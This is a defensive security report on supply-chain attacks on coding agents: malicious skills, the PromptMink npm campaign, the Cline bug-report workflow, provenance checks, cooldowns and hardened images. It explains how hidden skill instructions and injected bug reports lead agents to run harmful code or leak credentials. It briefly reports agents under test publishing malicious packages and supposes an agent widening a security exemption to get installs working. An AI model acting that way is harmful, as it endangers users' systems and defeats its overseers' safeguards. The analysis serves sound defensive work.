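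The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand the set to 1,070. Nearly half of them attacked the software supply chain, for instance by changing where a package manager downloads from. They gave each agent a standard request for the task the skill claimed to perform. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the outcomes, and two security experts checked a tenth of them and largely agreed.

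| Harness | Model | Wrote harmful code but didn't run it | Ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
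| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

According to the abstract, the attack succeeds in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases, whereas openly worded malicious instructions succeed in none. Bagmar and Saraf repeat this comparison, but the figures measure different things. The higher figures cover all eight combinations and include both harmful code that the agent ran and code that it only wrote. The zero counts only code that ran, and comes from Claude Code with Sonnet. For that combination, the hidden attack ran in 2.3 per cent of cases, so hiding the code helped the attacker, but by far less than the abstract suggests.

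Other figures in the table are probably too low, because technical errors count as failed attacks. If we leave the errors out, the share of harmful skills that ran rises from 25.5 to 72 per cent for OpenHands with MiniMax, and from 3.8 to 10 per cent for Codex. The attempts that ended in errors may have differed from the rest, so the recalculated figures are rough too.

The harness seems to have mattered a good deal for Sonnet as well as GLM-4.7, mostly by affecting whether the code it wrote was run. Sonnet ran harmful code from 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness's own protections nearly redundant, because Sonnet refused only five skills in Claude Code that it then ran in OpenHands, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. But if Sonnet had refused only five of the 115, it must have already written the code for at least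 78 of them in Claude Code without running it.

Few of the skills worked on every model. In Claude Code, only 17 of the 1,070 got harmful code past all three models. All three ran only one of those 17, a short script that pointed pip to another registry. Bagmar and Saraf's agents had the same weakness. Qu and colleagues suggest having several different models check each skill. This would have stopped most of their attacks, though an attacker who expected it could test a skill on all the models first.

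A static scanner flagged 90.7 per cent of the malicious skills, and 2.5 per cent got past both the scanner and a model. The set contained no harmless skills, so the test doesn't measure how often the scanner would wrongly flag one.

Both skill studies assume that the agent has loaded the malicious skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) notes that a skill takes effect only if the agent invokes it and follows its instructions. A developer may also have dozens of skills competing for the same task. The studies' rates therefore overstate the chance that a malicious skill in a marketplace harms someone who installs it.

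Qu and colleagues reported four weaknesses to vendors, who confirmed all four and fixed two. OpenHands added a warning telling the model not to trust repository content, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had worked before. Gemini CLI automatically trusted a project's settings when it ran unattended, so a repository could grant the agent permissions in advance. Codex's sandbox let the agent write package-manager settings inside the project, where they could redirect later installations. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without asking for separate permission.

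### PromptMink

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that may have targeted coding agents. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, named it PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for cryptocurrency developers. The malware stole passwords and wallet keys, and later versions also copied source code and gave the attackers remote access.

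The attackers used two layers of packages. The bait packages offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but they depended on other packages that did. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers republished the code under a new name that day and soon updated the bait to use it. The bait packages kept their reputation throughout. An agent that reads only the code of the package it chose would find nothing wrong, so a check also has to cover transitive dependencies.

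Pezo writes that coding agents "might have been" the attackers' real targets. He points to the large number of packages they published and to documentation that boasted about how well each one did its job. An agent searching for a package that fits its task exactly might find such a description convincing, but the description could also appeal to a person.

He found two projects that used the bait packages. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote that one of the packages had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a commit that credits Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to an automated trading program.

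Although anyone can edit a co-author line, the commit is good evidence that the malicious dependency got into a project Claude had worked on. It doesn't show that Claude found or chose the package, because the developer may have asked for it by name. The Moltbook post offers more evidence of the reason for the choice, but it relies on the bot's own account. Pezo makes the broader claim that the group's packages have fooled agents more successfully than people, but he gives no victim counts for either.

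A short cooldown would have done little to protect the trading program. By the February commit, attackers had been publishing malicious versions of the underlying package for more than four months, so an older release could have been just as harmful. ReversingLabs recommends giving the agent access to the company's own package scans, though the agent could ignore the results.

### The Cline case

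In the Cline case, the weak point was an agent that the coding assistant's developers used on their own project. In December 2025, they set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

The workflow could only read the source code, not change it, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a bug report, made Claude run code, and planted files in the cache for the release workflow to pick up. That would have given the attacker access to the publishing credentials. Limiting the agent's rights to the repository therefore didn't isolate the agent from the release workflow.

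Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't respond until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised release, which stayed up for about eight hours.

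The release's only addition was an install script that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) describes OpenClaw as a popular autonomous AI agent that people run on their own computers. Rizwan writes that Cline delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. But OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the release as malicious. That label seems fair for a package that installs another program without the user's consent, whatever the program does.

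Rizwan shows that the workflow let an attacker trick the AI agent into giving up the company's keys, and that somebody misused the npm token. He describes the step involving Claude only as something an attacker "could" do and doesn't identify a bug report that did it, though people sometimes describe it as what happened. But he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, so the token may well have leaked that way.

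Cline has since removed its AI workflows for bug reports and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It will not give any future automation of this kind write access or a shell. A one-day cooldown on new releases would have protected users from the unauthorised one.

### Attacks that begin after installation

Some malware targets coding assistants only after it is installed on the machine. SANDWORM_MODE and TrapDoor both did this, and the Miasma worm used configuration files. These cases show that attackers consider coding agents worth attacking, but not that an agent chose the malicious package, because the malware was already running when it reached the assistant.

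An agent's configuration can be valuable to an attacker because it may control which commands run without approval and which tools the agent starts. Qu and colleagues cite research by the security company Check Point on a flaw that let Claude Code's project files run commands and leak access keys. A developer who reviews only the source code of a downloaded project could miss such a file.

Agents can also be the source of an attack: Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had themselves published malicious packages.

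### Skills and MCP servers are dependencies too

A project that uses a skill depends on a stranger's work, just as it does when it installs a package. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding-agent systems and found that nine can load skills. Six of those nine load them from the same standard folder, so one malicious skill could work in several systems.

Developers can get a skill without choosing to install it. Claude Code loads personal skills from the user's folder and project skills from the repository, so a developer who copies a repository may also get its skills. Some harnesses, including Mistral Vibe, prompt the user to confirm that they trust a project before loading its skills. This helps with unfamiliar repositories, but developers will trust a project they work on every day, even if somebody has just changed one of its skills.

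*Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) explains that skills have no standard way to declare their dependencies, whereas package managers have manifests and lockfiles. A skill may name a package in its metadata, mention an MCP server in its instructions and install something else from a script. A tool that reads only the project's manifest will miss all three until the agent acts on them. Many skills also lack a stable version number or any record of who built them, so a user who copies one may not know when the original changes or where the copy came from. The mistaken `react-codeshift` command spread widely through copied skills.

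Some MCP servers are packages or container images that run on the developer's machine, and a company can pin their versions and check their provenance in the usual way. Others run on someone else's computer. The operator can change what the server does, or the tool descriptions that the model reads, without the developer downloading anything new, so a lockfile can't record the change.

Marketplaces offer little protection so far. Qu and colleagues report that SkillsMP, a public marketplace, listed more than 631,000 skills in March 2026 and required no security review. Mistral Vibe can fetch skills from a catalogue that records versions, which makes it easier to return to a known copy, but a version number doesn't show that anyone has examined the skill.

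Until marketplaces do more, a company can treat skills much like source code by keeping approved skills in its own repository, pinning each one to an exact commit, and preventing agents from changing them. Reviewers should look especially closely at the packages, registries and outside services that a skill mentions, since both skill studies found attacks there. The same applies to MCP settings and to files that grant the agent permissions.

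If a malicious skill slips through, an install-time check can still stop a bad package, but it won't stop a skill that has the agent write harmful code directly into the project. Some of Qu and colleagues' skills did this with configuration templates that gave a container far more access to its host than it needed. Confining the agent doesn't help once the project is deployed, so someone has to notice the extra permissions before then.

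## Can proof of origin tell an attack from an ordinary release?

Whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline used a stolen npm token, which works from any computer. A release uploaded with a stolen token or account bypasses the project's build workflow, so it may lack the provenance that the workflow normally adds. An installer could treat missing provenance as a warning. Other attackers take over the build workflow itself, so their malicious releases have genuine provenance.

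### Axios and LiteLLM: stolen accounts

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios from the npm account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Saayman's postmortem, excerpted in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), describes how the attacker got into his computer using impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attacker also controlled his GitHub account and deleted warnings that outsiders posted there. Another maintainer tried to intervene but couldn't lock the attacker out because the stolen account had higher permissions. The malicious versions stayed online for about three hours, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*.

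Earlier Axios releases had come through a trusted publisher, but the attacker's two had no provenance, so comparing them with the package's history would have revealed the difference. The same comparison fails for LiteLLM. In March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish four malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Santos-Grueiro found that neither package had published attestations before, so a missing attestation would not have distinguished the malicious releases from earlier ones.

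### TanStack: a hijacked workflow

TanStack publishes JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to the project's postmortem, which InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises. SLSA (2026) draws on the same postmortem and describes three steps:

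1. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the repository's own rights. The attacker opened a pull request containing malicious code.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow would later load, a weakness that Cline's workflows also had.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

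The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, TanStack stressed that nobody had stolen an npm token.

Several reports said the packages had valid provenance at SLSA's Build L3, which would mean the highest build level had failed. SLSA disputes this. npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. L3 forbids one build from tampering with another's cache, so a build service that met L3 would have blocked the second step.

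The attack was part of a series named after Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that first spread through npm in September 2025. It steals publishing credentials from the machines it infects, then uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. The first wave reached 195 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the TanStack version could also add hooks to Claude Code so that the malware ran again at every launch.

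After a second large wave, npm revoked its permanent publishing tokens in December 2025 and encouraged maintainers to adopt trusted publishing. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), published that February, predicted that trusted publishing everywhere "would almost completely erase" the problem. Three months later, the TanStack attacker published through a trusted publisher, and others followed:

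| Date in 2026 | Project | How the attacker got in | What the provenance recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | TanStack | Planted code in the release workflow's cache | The usual repository, workflow and branch |
| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud console packages | Used a maintainer's account to push a counterfeit release workflow | The usual repository, but a throwaway branch |
| 4 August | keyv, a caching library | Used a hijacked GitHub account to push malicious code to the main branch | The usual repository and workflow |
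| 9 September | dforge-mcp, an MCP server | Used stolen push access to rewrite the release workflow | The attacker's own commit |

The Red Hat attacker released infected versions of 32 packages in 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. The Shai-Hulud worm spread from keyv to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. Closing off permanent tokens may have pushed attackers towards workflows, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Axios attacker still succeeded using a stolen account.

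### A rule that looks for missing evidence

Santos-Grueiro tested the pnpm rule mentioned earlier, `no-downgrade`, which blocks releases with weaker evidence than their predecessors. The rule is off by default. It ranks a release from a trusted publisher highest, one with only provenance next, and one with neither last. pnpm compares each stable release with every stable release of the package published before it, and blocks the new one if it ranks below the best of them.

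In a test on 27 September 2026, pnpm 10.29.3 tried to resolve the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 recently updated ones, along with their dependencies. With the rule on, it refused 16 of the popular packages (1.6 per cent) and 76 of the others (7.6 per cent). A week later, it refused 9.2 per cent of a new sample of recently updated packages.

These 92 failures came from 34 blocked releases. In 83 cases, the blocked release was a dependency of the requested package, so users could get the error without ever having heard of the blocked package. All 16 popular packages were tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, and coding agents probably install such tools often. Ten of the 34 releases were backports, which bring a change to an older version line after a newer line exists, and these caused 53 of the failures.

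### How a security fix looks like a takeover

One backport, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. The semver library compares version numbers, and npm users download it about a billion times a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a specially written input stall a program, and released the fix as 7.5.2 with provenance. In July a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x line and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. pnpm orders releases by date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the newer 7.x line and rejects the fix as a "possible package takeover".

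The Axios attacker also used an older line. Of the two malicious versions, 0.30.4 followed 0.30.3, which the real maintainers had published without provenance under the same account. To the rule, all three releases look alike:

| | semver 6.3.1 | Axios 0.30.3 | Axios 0.30.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it | A maintainer | A maintainer | The attacker |
| An earlier release had stronger evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
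| Evidence on this release | None | None | None |
| pnpm's rule | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The same rule applied to each version line separately | Installs | Installs | Installs |
| A strict one-day cooldown | Installs after a day | Installs after a day | Never installs, because npm removed it within hours |

A pnpm user asked for releases to be compared only within the same version line, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, this change removed at most 59 of the 92 failures, but it also let through three malicious releases that the original rule flags, including Axios 0.30.4. A pnpm maintainer had objected to the change because someone with a stolen token can publish on any line.

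pnpm's developers added an age limit instead, beyond which the rule no longer checks a release. Every release that blocked a popular package was at least 629 days old, so a limit of one year removed all 16 failures. But the age limit doesn't help with new backports. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, backported a security fix to three older lines on the same day. They published two of the backports through their trusted publisher and one by hand, and pnpm blocks the one published by hand. Five days later the project released that fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

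Many users write exemptions to avoid the false alarms. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that enable the rule, and 994 of them exempt semver 6.3.1 by name, which is reasonable for one reviewed version. But 290 repositories exempt whole packages, and anyone who exempted all of Axios to get 0.30.3 would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4. An agent that meets the error during an unattended build may well choose the broader exemption, because it gets more installations working. The list of exemptions therefore needs the same protection from the agent as the rule.

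### What the rule would have caught

npm and PyPI no longer serve the malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials from advisories and postmortems. They cover 41 malicious releases, and the rule flags 17 of them:

| Attack | Strongest earlier evidence | Malicious releases flagged | Ordinary releases flagged within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope (2018) | None | 0 of 1 | 0 |
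| ua-parser-js (2021) | None | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| coa and rc (2021) | None | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Ultralytics (2024) | Attestation | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| @rspack/core (2024) | Provenance | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| eslint-config-prettier (2025) | Provenance | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| nx (2025) | Provenance | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| chalk and debug (2025) | None | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| @ctrl/tinycolor (2025) | None | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| posthog-node (2025) | None | 0 of 3 | 0 |
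| LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) | None | 0 of 4 | 56 |
| Axios (2026) | Trusted publisher | 2 of 2 | 2 |

The rule flags every malicious release of a package that had previously published evidence, and no other malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro applied the same logic to attestations on PyPI, which pnpm doesn't serve. The 56 ordinary releases flagged in the LiteLLM row show that adopting attestations unevenly causes false alarms. LiteLLM began publishing them after the attack, but many of its later releases lacked them.

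The perfect score among packages with earlier evidence depends partly on the reconstruction's assumption that none of the 41 malicious releases had evidence. For @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier, Santos-Grueiro inferred this from other facts about the attacks. The attackers also had no reason to imitate evidence that hardly anyone checked. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. For 13 of them, provenance from any repository, even one the attacker owned, would have been enough, because the rule checks only what kind of evidence a release has. For the two Axios releases, the attacker controlled the npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

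To cover more attacks, he also examined every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026. Of 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised, 289 (17.5 per cent) had earlier evidence that the rule could use. That share depends heavily on a few campaigns, since two waves supplied about half of the 289. He allowed for this by resampling whole incidents, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 6.5 to 43.9 per cent. The rule would have flagged at most 507 of 4,229 malicious versions, or 12 per cent.

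The same records include 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. The rule flags none of them. The count of 46 packages is probably too low, because the TanStack and Red Hat attacks alone affected 74. The census left out packages with a short release history, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why a strict identity check raises so many alarms

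An installer could also record who signed earlier releases and raise an alert when the signer changes. This check is called an identity pin and is a form of trust on first use. It could catch an attacker who adds provenance from their own repository, since pnpm's rule would accept that provenance.

The difficulty is the branch or tag in the signing certificate, which gives a project that signs from release tags a new identity at every release. Santos-Grueiro replayed four versions of the check on 165 npm and PyPI packages with at least two keyless signatures. The table gives the share of packages that set off at least one alert:

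| What has to match | npm | PyPI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full identity | 67.1% | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| The full identity, but with any tag accepted | 48.1% | 14.0% | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file | 20.3% | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Repository | 10.1% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Ignoring the branch and tag removes most of the alerts. GitHub's verification command ignores both by default, so few users would see as many alerts as the first row suggests. But the branch was the only unusual part of the Red Hat releases. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted them because trusted publishing checked the workflow's filename and allowed any branch. A pin that ignores branches would have accepted them too. A pin that accepts any tag but keeps branch names, as Santos-Grueiro recommends, would probably have raised an alert, though an attacker who can push a branch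 can usually also create a tag.

None of these pins would have flagged the TanStack releases, because every part of their identity was correct. The pins also flag none of the 41 reconstructed releases, because those releases have no signature to check against the pinned signer. Both the pin and pnpm's rule are therefore needed.

### Waiting a day instead

Santos-Grueiro also replayed a cooldown, which uses no evidence. The reconstructed releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

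pnpm's rule flags all five releases that get past the one-day cooldown, so the two together stop all 41. That result is weaker than it sounds. The five belong to @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier, the two cases where Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious releases lacked provenance. If they had it, the evidence check would have added nothing to the cooldown.

The results are less favourable in the larger set of advisories, where only 76 per cent of the malicious versions had an advisory within a day and 83 per cent within a week. npm often removes a release before anyone publishes the advisory, so a cooldown may have kept out a larger share.

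Unlike the evidence check, a cooldown can also help against a hijacked workflow. The malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. But attackers can adapt by waiting it out, and the replay covers attacks from a time when few users had a cooldown.

Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default, but it installs a release less than a day old if nothing older meets the request. An agent that asks for an exact version published an hour ago will therefore get it. If a company sets the cooldown explicitly, current versions of pnpm enforce it strictly. The evidence check exempts releases older than a set age limit, so that limit must then be longer than the cooldown. In 157 of 588 repositories that used both settings, the limit wasn't longer, so each release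 was exempt from the check by the time the cooldown allowed it.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

An attacker could also exploit trusted publishing without a stolen credential or access to the project's workflow. npm identified a trusted publisher by the name of its GitHub repository. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available for someone else to register. The new owner could then get permission to publish the package by adding a workflow file with the right filename.

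Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw, carried out the full attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages. Together they have just over a million downloads a month, so most are obscure. GitHub confirmed the report to Help Net Security and said it had shipped fixes (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Bloom researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

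GitHub already gives every repository a permanent number that survives renaming. The workflow's identity token included this number, but npm didn't check it. GitHub had warned about recycled repository names in April 2026, when it announced a new token format that protects access to cloud services by adding permanent numbers to the identity (GitHub, 2026). Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. GitHub validated it three days later but didn't announce the fix until 2 October.

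A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Help Net Security notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether the fix also covers older configurations that had already been used to publish. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab has the same weakness.

A malicious release made this way would have had valid provenance. Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance names the project's real repository, which works if they compare it with the project's current address. But if a company's list still contains the old name, the attacker's repository matches it exactly, so it would be safer for rules to compare permanent ID numbers than names.

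Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more serious. It estimates, from monitoring dozens of organisations, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), Bloom also reports that it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The package was open to takeover, but there is no sign in the account that anyone had taken it over.

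### What defenders of provenance reply

SLSA concedes that provenance didn't protect TanStack's users, but says it still makes many attacks harder. An attacker who publishes from another repository, or who has stolen only an npm token, can't produce provenance that names the real repository, as long as repository names can't be reused. To do that, the attacker has to break into the project's repository or build service. This takes more work than using a stolen token, though the 2026 cases show that attackers are quite capable of it.

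Better isolation would close one of those routes. A project on GitHub can reach Build L3 by running its releases through a shared workflow that it doesn't write. That means trusting whoever controls the workflow. Isolation would have blocked the attack on TanStack, and catalogues that rebuild packages from source would have kept out the malware. Neither would have worked against the attack on keyv, because the malicious code was already in the source.

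Provenance can also help investigators. Sigstore's log still records the commit behind the malicious dforge-mcp release, although users can no longer download that version in the normal way. The record from the Red Hat attack includes the name of the attacker's throwaway branch. At TanStack, both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, and SLSA says an alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the attack by hours. SLSA made this judgement in hindsight, and an attacker who knew of the alert could try to make the run succeed.

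Registries could use the evidence to set rules for everyone. npm and crates.io already let a project refuse uploads made with tokens. Santos-Grueiro calculates that, of the 41 reconstructed releases, this setting would have stopped the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 they published from a hijacked account.

A stricter rule would accept releases only from the repository the project has registered. It would have refused the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule, without requiring every user to turn on a check. It would also have refused at least 31 of the 34 releases behind the failed installs, so maintainers would have to send backports through their workflow, which some may not want to do. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, considers manual publishing with strong authentication the most secure choice for many projects,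 especially those with a few trusted maintainers. An honest release can therefore lack provenance because its maintainers followed good advice.

npm also offers staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release with a second factor before it goes live. Since September 2026 that approval has had to wait for a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Malware running inside a build workflow can't supply the second factor, so this should stop attacks like the one on TanStack if the project allows no other way to publish. It also depends on the maintainer noticing that a release is unexpected.

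An attacker who controls a maintainer's account may be able to change any of these settings. Santos-Grueiro therefore suggests that registries delay such changes and record them publicly to give users time to react. npm adopted a related delay in June 2026 and now puts high-impact accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours after a change of email address, according to GitHub. The Axios attacker had changed the address on the stolen account, so the delay might have prevented those releases, but another attacker could avoid it by leaving the address unchanged.

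## Do hardened images prevent break-ins or only lower vulnerability counts?

A hardened base image leaves an attacker less software to exploit, whereas checks on a release's provenance or age try to keep malicious code out. Vendors usually describe the benefit of hardening as fewer known vulnerabilities or a smaller attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker could try to exploit). Either measure can fall a long way without making a break-in much less likely.

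### What a scanner counts

A container scanner compares an image's package lists with known CVEs, usually without running the image. A match therefore doesn't show that the service runs the flawed code, or that an outsider can send the input that triggers the flaw.

Matching by version number can also go wrong. In March 2026 attackers released a malicious version 0.69.4 of Trivy, a widely used scanner from Aqua Security. Chainguard had compiled its own 0.69.4 from clean source, but *Secure-by-default* warns that scanners may flag Chainguard's image as compromised because the version numbers match. Publishers can correct such errors with a VEX statement. For example, Chainguard's *CGA-8ww4-6485-2mx8* lists another of its Trivy packages as not affected because the package doesn't contain the malicious code. A VEX statement that wrongly ruled out a vulnerability would lower the count just as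 much as a correct one.

Scanners can also miss a library that a developer copied into an image without using a package manager, because it may not be on any package list. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes a tool called DAVS that looks for such files. It detected 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real images, more than standard scanners did. If an image's builder deleted the package lists, a scanner that relies on them could report the image as clean even though every flaw remained.

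The count also depends heavily on which scanner a company uses. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven tools on 48 images from Docker Hub. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities. To compare two tools, the researchers divided the number of findings the tools shared by the number that either one reported:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On a scale where identical reports score 1, Trivy and another scanner, Grype, scored 0.694, and no other pair scored above 0.38. Docker Hub listed eight of the images as free of vulnerabilities, yet every tool found vulnerabilities among them, including Docker's own Scout, which found 14. The best explanation for the disagreement was that the tools consult different databases.

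Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, found even less agreement among three vulnerability scanners in a much larger sample of 52,895 images, chosen for how often people download them or build on them. Only 2.7 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in all three scanners' results, and 66.8 per cent appeared in only one scanner's. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel runs competed for its cache, which may explain some of the gap. A separate tool flagged possible passwords and keys in 76.9 per cent of the images, but when the researchers labelled its hits by hand, 99.7 per cent weren't credentials.

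In the same study, 93.4 per cent of the images had at least one critical vulnerability. Because a warning about critical vulnerabilities applies to nearly every popular image, a company can't use it to predict which of its services somebody will break into.

Severity ratings have also become less complete. Holterhoff reports that since April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database has fully scored only priority entries, and that about 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025 had no severity score. A scan that shows only critical flaws may leave out unscored ones, which can make its count low. To test a vendor's claim of "zero CVEs", a buyer should scan the old and new images on the same day, with the same tool and settings.

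### From 200 findings to six

Suppose a scanner reports 200 findings in the web service from the opening section. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary base image | Hardened base image |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the scanner reports | 200 | 8 |
| After merging repeated reports of the same flaw | 150 | 8 |
| After removing flaws whose code isn't in this build | 140 | 8 |
| After removing packages the service never runs | 30 | 8 |
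| After removing flaws that outside input can't reach | 5 | 3 |
| After adding one flaw the scanner missed | 6 | 4 |

With the ordinary base, most findings are in packages the service never runs, such as a text editor. Outside input can reach five of the reported flaws, two in system libraries and three in the web framework the agent installed. The missed flaw is in a library somebody copied into the image by hand.

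The hardened base leaves out the unused packages and includes patched system libraries. The eight remaining findings are all in packages the agent installed. The scanner's count has fallen by 96 per cent, but the number of exploitable flaws has fallen only from six to four. If most of the exploitable flaws had been in system libraries, the hardened base would have removed most of them too.

A shorter report is useful in itself. Docker argues that when most findings come from unused packages, the few that need attention are easy to miss. In this example, a developer would notice the three reachable flaws in the web framework much sooner in a list of eight than in a list of 200, though somebody would still have to fix them.

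### What happens when researchers shrink an image

Debloating means removing unneeded files from an existing image. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) reports that debloating machine-learning containers removed between 66 and 99 per cent of their known vulnerabilities. The containers with the most unneeded software didn't always lose the most vulnerabilities.

The results vary more for scientific software. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020) reduced five images to the files they needed. This removed more than 70 per cent of the detected vulnerabilities from one image but less than 1 per cent from another. Updating packages also lowered the counts, and the two methods worked best together. Removing files doesn't fix flaws in software the application needs, so a small image still requires patches.

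*The Cure is in the Cause* (2023) notes that researchers had tested debloating tools such as Cimplifier and SlimToolKit on only a limited number of containers, and that the tools couldn't process some of them. Cimplifier selects what to keep by monitoring the application as it runs. A tool that works this way could delete a file needed only for a rare request, and the mistake might not appear until a user makes that request. Vendors of hardened images avoid this problem by choosing which components to include from the start.

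These figures count vulnerabilities before and after hardening, not break-ins. To measure protection, researchers would have to run the same attacks against ordinary and hardened versions of a service, or compare how often intruders got into similar ordinary and hardened services in use. Without such a comparison, a 99 per cent drop in CVEs doesn't show that risk fell by the same amount.

### Up to 95 per cent of what?

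Docker (2025) claimed at launch that its hardened images have an attack surface "up to 95% smaller". Docker's *What are hardened images and why use them?* repeats the figure and attributes it to removing shells, package managers and other tools. InfoQ reported the reduction as a comparison with traditional base images. None of these pages explains what Docker measured, or on which images.

The number doesn't match either reduction in an illustration from Docker's 2026 guide, where an image with 400 packages and 200 known CVEs shrinks to one with 30 packages and fewer than five CVEs. That is 92.5 per cent fewer packages and more than 97.5 per cent fewer CVEs. Docker's one real example, an image it uses internally for Node, a JavaScript runtime, lost more than 98 per cent of its packages and all its reported vulnerabilities.

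The claim is most plausible as a rough best case for how much software an image leaves out. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of attacks will fail. After a web service moves to a hardened base, an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the code that handles uploads from strangers.

### What a hardened base changes in an attack

Removing the shell and package manager may slow an intruder who has exploited a flaw in a running service and wants to explore the network. It may also stop a simple automated attack.

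A malicious Python package doesn't need those tools. The service needs Python to run, and Python's standard library can read files, get passwords from environment variables and open network connections.

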